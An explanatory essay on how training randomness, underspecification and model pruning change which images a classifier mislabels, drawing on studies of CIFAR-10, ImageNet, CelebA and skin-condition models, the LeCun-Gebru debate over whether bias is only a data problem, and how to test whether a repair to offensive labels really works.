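Testing whether missing photographs caused an error requires adding them and retraining the classifier. Google could have trained one set of models with 10,000 extra photographs of Black people and another with 10,000 extra photographs of other people in similar lighting, then compared how often each set labeled new photographs of Black people as gorillas. If the label became rarer only in the first set, the shortage of photographs of Black people was a cause. If it became rarer in both, the original classifier was trained on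 too few photographs of people in general.

Influence functions can help to plan such a test, because the formula can also estimate the effect of adding examples. If another 10 is added as a fifth number, the estimated increase in the prediction is 1.875, and the true increase is 1.5. Such a rough estimate may be good enough to choose between several sets of new photographs before paying for a training run, but somebody has to collect the photographs first.

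## Errors that change when a model is retrained on the same data

Suppose Google had collected those photographs and trained a new classifier that labelled Alciné's concert pictures correctly. The extra photographs might have corrected the error, but the label might also have changed if Google had retrained on the old collection alone.

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, and many developers also crop or flip the images at random. A number called the random seed determines all of these choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, and any error that only one of them makes can't be due to the data alone.

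### One test picture in 60,000 training runs

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on the small pictures in CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst. The network labeled one test picture correctly in 36.2% of the runs.

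We can also use Jordan's figures to estimate how many mistakes change from one run to the next. If a picture gets a wrong label in a share *e* of all runs, the chance that the first of two runs gets it wrong and the second gets it right is *e* × (1 − *e*). Over the 10,000 test pictures, these chances add up to about 210. A typical run makes 558 mistakes, so a second run with a new seed would correct about 210 of them (38%) and make about 210 new ones.

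Retraining fixes about as many errors as it introduces, so overall accuracy barely changes. The small differences in accuracy between runs are mostly luck. Jordan split the test pictures into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. A developer who trained many times and kept the model with the best score would therefore gain almost no accuracy on new pictures.

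### Equal scores on the usual test

That reassuring result holds for new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, but some models really are better than others on other kinds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test. These models may behave very differently in use, and which one the developers get depends on chance.

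A tiny model shows how this could happen with the thermometer. Suppose it computes the score for "gun" as

score = *a* × (metal barrel) + *b* × (dark grip)

where each bracket is 1 if the picture shows that feature and 0 if not. In the training data, every gun has both features and nothing else has either, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Since the features always appear together, gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by equal amounts, and the difference between them stays as it was at the random start:

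| | Random start | After training | Score of a thermometer in a dark hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.3 | *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Run 2 | *a* = −0.3, *b* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both models are right about every picture that resembles the training data. The thermometer has no metal barrel, but the hand looks like a dark grip, so the picture's score is *b*. With a threshold of 0.5, only the model from the second run labels it "gun".

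D'Amour and colleagues distinguish errors that change with retraining from errors caused by a spurious signal that improves accuracy on the usual test. Their example of the second kind is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had made around suspicious spots. Training favors that signal in every run, so changing the random seed wouldn't help.

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with a different seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, by repeating only its last stage of training with different seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on artificially damaged versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

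| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | BiT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, a set of natural photographs, so the largest figures may overstate the problem for a photo app.

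D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, trained with different random seeds. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but small groups give noisier figures. To allow for this, they shuffled the skin types among the pictures and checked how much variation remained. Of the four skin types they tested, only type IV showed more variation in accuracy than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that low would turn up by luck about 11% of the time. They call the finding exploratory, and it is weak evidence that the seed affects people with darker skin more. They found stronger evidence for an effect of camera type. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test (*p* = 0.007).

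### Why results for small groups vary

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) investigates the source of this variation, mainly with a small network that predicts people's income from census data. Across 50 runs, the overall score hardly changed, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. The gap varied about as much when only the order of the training data changed between runs, while changing only the starting weights had little effect on it.

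The most recent training steps had the most influence on the gap between groups, so it also rose and fell within a single run. Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation to under-represented groups, for which the model's predictions are less certain and change more easily. They could widen or narrow the gap by choosing the order of the training data in one final pass.

The order may matter less in other networks. Jordan reviews earlier studies that reached different conclusions about whether the order or the starting weights matter more. In one, changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as using a new seed. Jordan got the same result, though it depended on how long training lasted.

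In a dataset of face photographs, accuracy on Asian people, who were a minority, depended more on the random seed than on the training settings, according to *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Accuracy varied even more for the smaller groups defined by both race and age.

Recent measurements on large models give very different impressions:

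- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to new object-detection tasks from a few examples. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the score averaged 28% of its mean, and ranged from 12% to 43% across eight datasets.
- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters three times. Its benchmark scores had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But all three runs used the data in the same order, so the paper treats these figures as a lower bound.
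- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured gaps between groups, but in speech recognition. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between six runs was 2.7 times as wide as the range of uncertainty that a single run would report.

Few-shot training probably explains much of the instability in the detection scores, because a handful of examples only loosely determines what a model learns. None of the three papers counted offensive labels, so it is still unclear how much the rate of "gorilla" or "criminal" labels from a model like CLIP would change with a new seed. Random variation between training runs may, for example, partly explain why extra LAION data had opposite effects on small and large models.

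### Errors added by compression

A model's errors can also change after training. Developers often compress a model to fit on a phone, for instance by pruning it (setting most of its weights to zero). *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) studied networks that classify celebrities in portraits as blond or not blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. The team trained 30 models at each level of pruning so that chance differences between runs would largely average out.

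Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The paper reports relative changes for each group, which imply these error rates before and after pruning:

| | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.2% → 8.9% | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Men | 2.4% → 3.0% | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Older men | 2.5% → 3.7% | 1.1% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 71.5% |

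Hooker and colleagues emphasise the middle column, which shows how often the models wrongly labelled people blond. That rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and it doubled for older men. These are large increases in small rates, of between 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. Errors of all kinds rose by about a quarter for both men and women. The clearest disparity is by age, since errors rose by 49% for older men and 8% for younger men.

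The effect is less closely tied to the rarity of blond men than the paper suggests. The middle column covers men who are *not* blond, and by the paper's figures they make up about 44% of the non-blond people in the test. The pictures that changed labels were already hard to classify. Where the usual label differed between pruned and unpruned models, even the unpruned models were right only about half the time. Pruning evidently changes the labels of pictures that could easily have been labeled either way, as retraining with a new seed does.

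Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that careful pruning can avoid much of the harm. They used the same collection, but trained for longer, chose which weights to prune across the whole network instead of layer by layer, and usually taught each model all 40 labels at once. They measured bias amplification, or how far a model exaggerates a link between a label and a group. If women are 70% of the people with oval faces but 85% of the people the model labels "oval face", the amplification is 0.15.

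Bias had not risen significantly when 90% to 95% of the weights were removed. When more were removed, bias amplification grew while accuracy stayed near 91%, slightly above the unpruned model's 90.4%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the heavily pruned model was an improvement. At up to 90% pruning, the amplification almost disappeared after each label's threshold was adjusted so that the model assigned the label about as often as it should. The adjustment used no information about people's groups.

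How the models were trained had a larger effect than moderate pruning. For "oval face", amplification was 0.15 in an unpruned model trained on that label alone and 0.04 in one trained on all 40 labels. Both models used the same photographs, but the second also learned from 39 more labels per photograph, so the models differed in more than design.

Averages can hide changes in language models too. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that one compression method left the models' overall bias score almost unchanged. In a 13-billion-parameter model, another method raised the bias score for age by 9.4 and lowered the score for race and gender combined by 1.2.

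### Whether bias is a data problem

These results are relevant to a public argument from June 2020. PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurry portraits into sharp ones, had turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He pointed out that PULSE relied on a collection of mainly white faces, and predicted that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reprints the exchange.

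LeCun's prediction is very plausible, and his general argument is serious. Older systems used features that people designed by hand, which could favour some groups. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, and nothing in a general-purpose network favours people of a certain type. LeCun therefore considered data the primary source of bias in modern systems, though he also listed the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and how people use the system.

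The seed experiments partly support him. A random seed has no connection with race or gender, so it should not hurt the same group in run after run. If nearly every run makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women, something other than the seed must be responsible. Ghate and colleagues' comparison of CLIP-type models pointed to the training dataset and found that architecture had little influence, even across 55 architectures. In the test on celebrities, unpruned models missed 63% of blond men but only 19% of blond women, probably because blond men were so rare in the data. Pruning raised those error rates by only about 5 percentage points for men and 8 for women.

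Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who worked on AI ethics at Google at the time, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to VentureBeat, she had argued in a tutorial shortly before that fairness is also about society and how people use the technology to marginalise others. A face recogniser that works equally well for everyone can still be used to track a minority. Experiments with seeds or pruning can't refute that point, because it concerns how people use a model that works. LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions, much like the Google insiders who disagreed about the gorilla label.

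Other researchers objected on technical grounds, including El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who argued that the loss matters too. In El Mhamdi's example, a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised the average squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised the absolute error. The example seems to have the two losses reversed. If 70% of people have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30% have 0.2, the best single guess is the mean, 0.62, under squared error and the median, 0.8, under absolute error. The general point is still correct, because the same data lead to different answers under different losses.

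Sara Hooker, who had led the compression study, made the fullest case that a model's design contributes to these errors in an essay, *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021). Her strongest argument is that rebalancing the data is costly and requires developers to know beforehand which features will cause trouble and to have labels for the groups concerned. They often have neither the knowledge nor the labels, and changing the model can sometimes help without them, as the threshold adjustment did. According to FinRegLab's summary of the essay, accuracy for under-represented groups can also be affected by the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any individual in its data.

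Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) further support Hooker's position in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. They automatically searched architectures and training settings for face recognition and found models fairer and more accurate than the usual ones. Their claim that biases are "inherent" to architectures is too strong, because a better architecture can reduce a bias that the data introduced.

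In the thermometer example, the model avoids the error with the first run's starting weights. Adding a picture of a dark-gripped tool labeled "tool" also prevents the error, because *b* then has to be zero. Changing either the data or the run removes the error, so both are causes. The experiments show that a model does not merely reflect its data. For the insulting labels, nobody knows how much of the gap between groups comes from the data and how much from the run. Measuring this would require several training runs on each of several datasets, with several model designs.

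### Checking a repair on more than one model

A developer who retrains a model to test a fix may credit the fix with corrections that happened by chance. Investigators tend to test on photographs that the old model got wrong. In Jordan's experiment, retraining with a new random seed alone would correct about 38% of those errors, so a useless fix would appear to correct that many. To avoid this mistake, the developer should also retrain on the old data without the fix and compare the two sets of retrained models.

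Testing a repair on a single photograph also takes several runs. The picture that got the correct label in 36.2% of Jordan's runs would get three correct labels in a row about 5% of the time even if the repair did nothing. For a picture that is right in 60.7% of runs, that chance falls below 5% only with seven correct labels in a row.

Rates for whole groups are easier to compare. If the rate of insulting labels varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and the maker trains *k* models with the repair and *k* without, then

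standard error of the difference = *s* × √(2 ÷ *k*)

Suppose that *s* is 2 percentage points. With one model of each kind, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a fall from 10% to 7% could easily be chance. With eight of each, the standard error is 1 point, and the same fall is fairly convincing. Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating *s* with less compute by measuring how much the gap varies between late checkpoints of a single run. This worked for their small networks, but somebody would have to check it on large ones.

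Retraining can undo even a well-tested repair. Switching off a neuron or a layer repairs only one set of weights, and the same association may sit elsewhere after retraining. Changing an underlying model also doesn't necessarily change the products built on it. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that when developers connect different versions of CLIP to a language model and train the combination, the results become similar whichever version they started from, so less bias in CLIP did not reliably mean less bias in the finished system. Google's block on the word "gorilla" doesn't depend on the weights, so it keeps working however often the company retrains its classifier.
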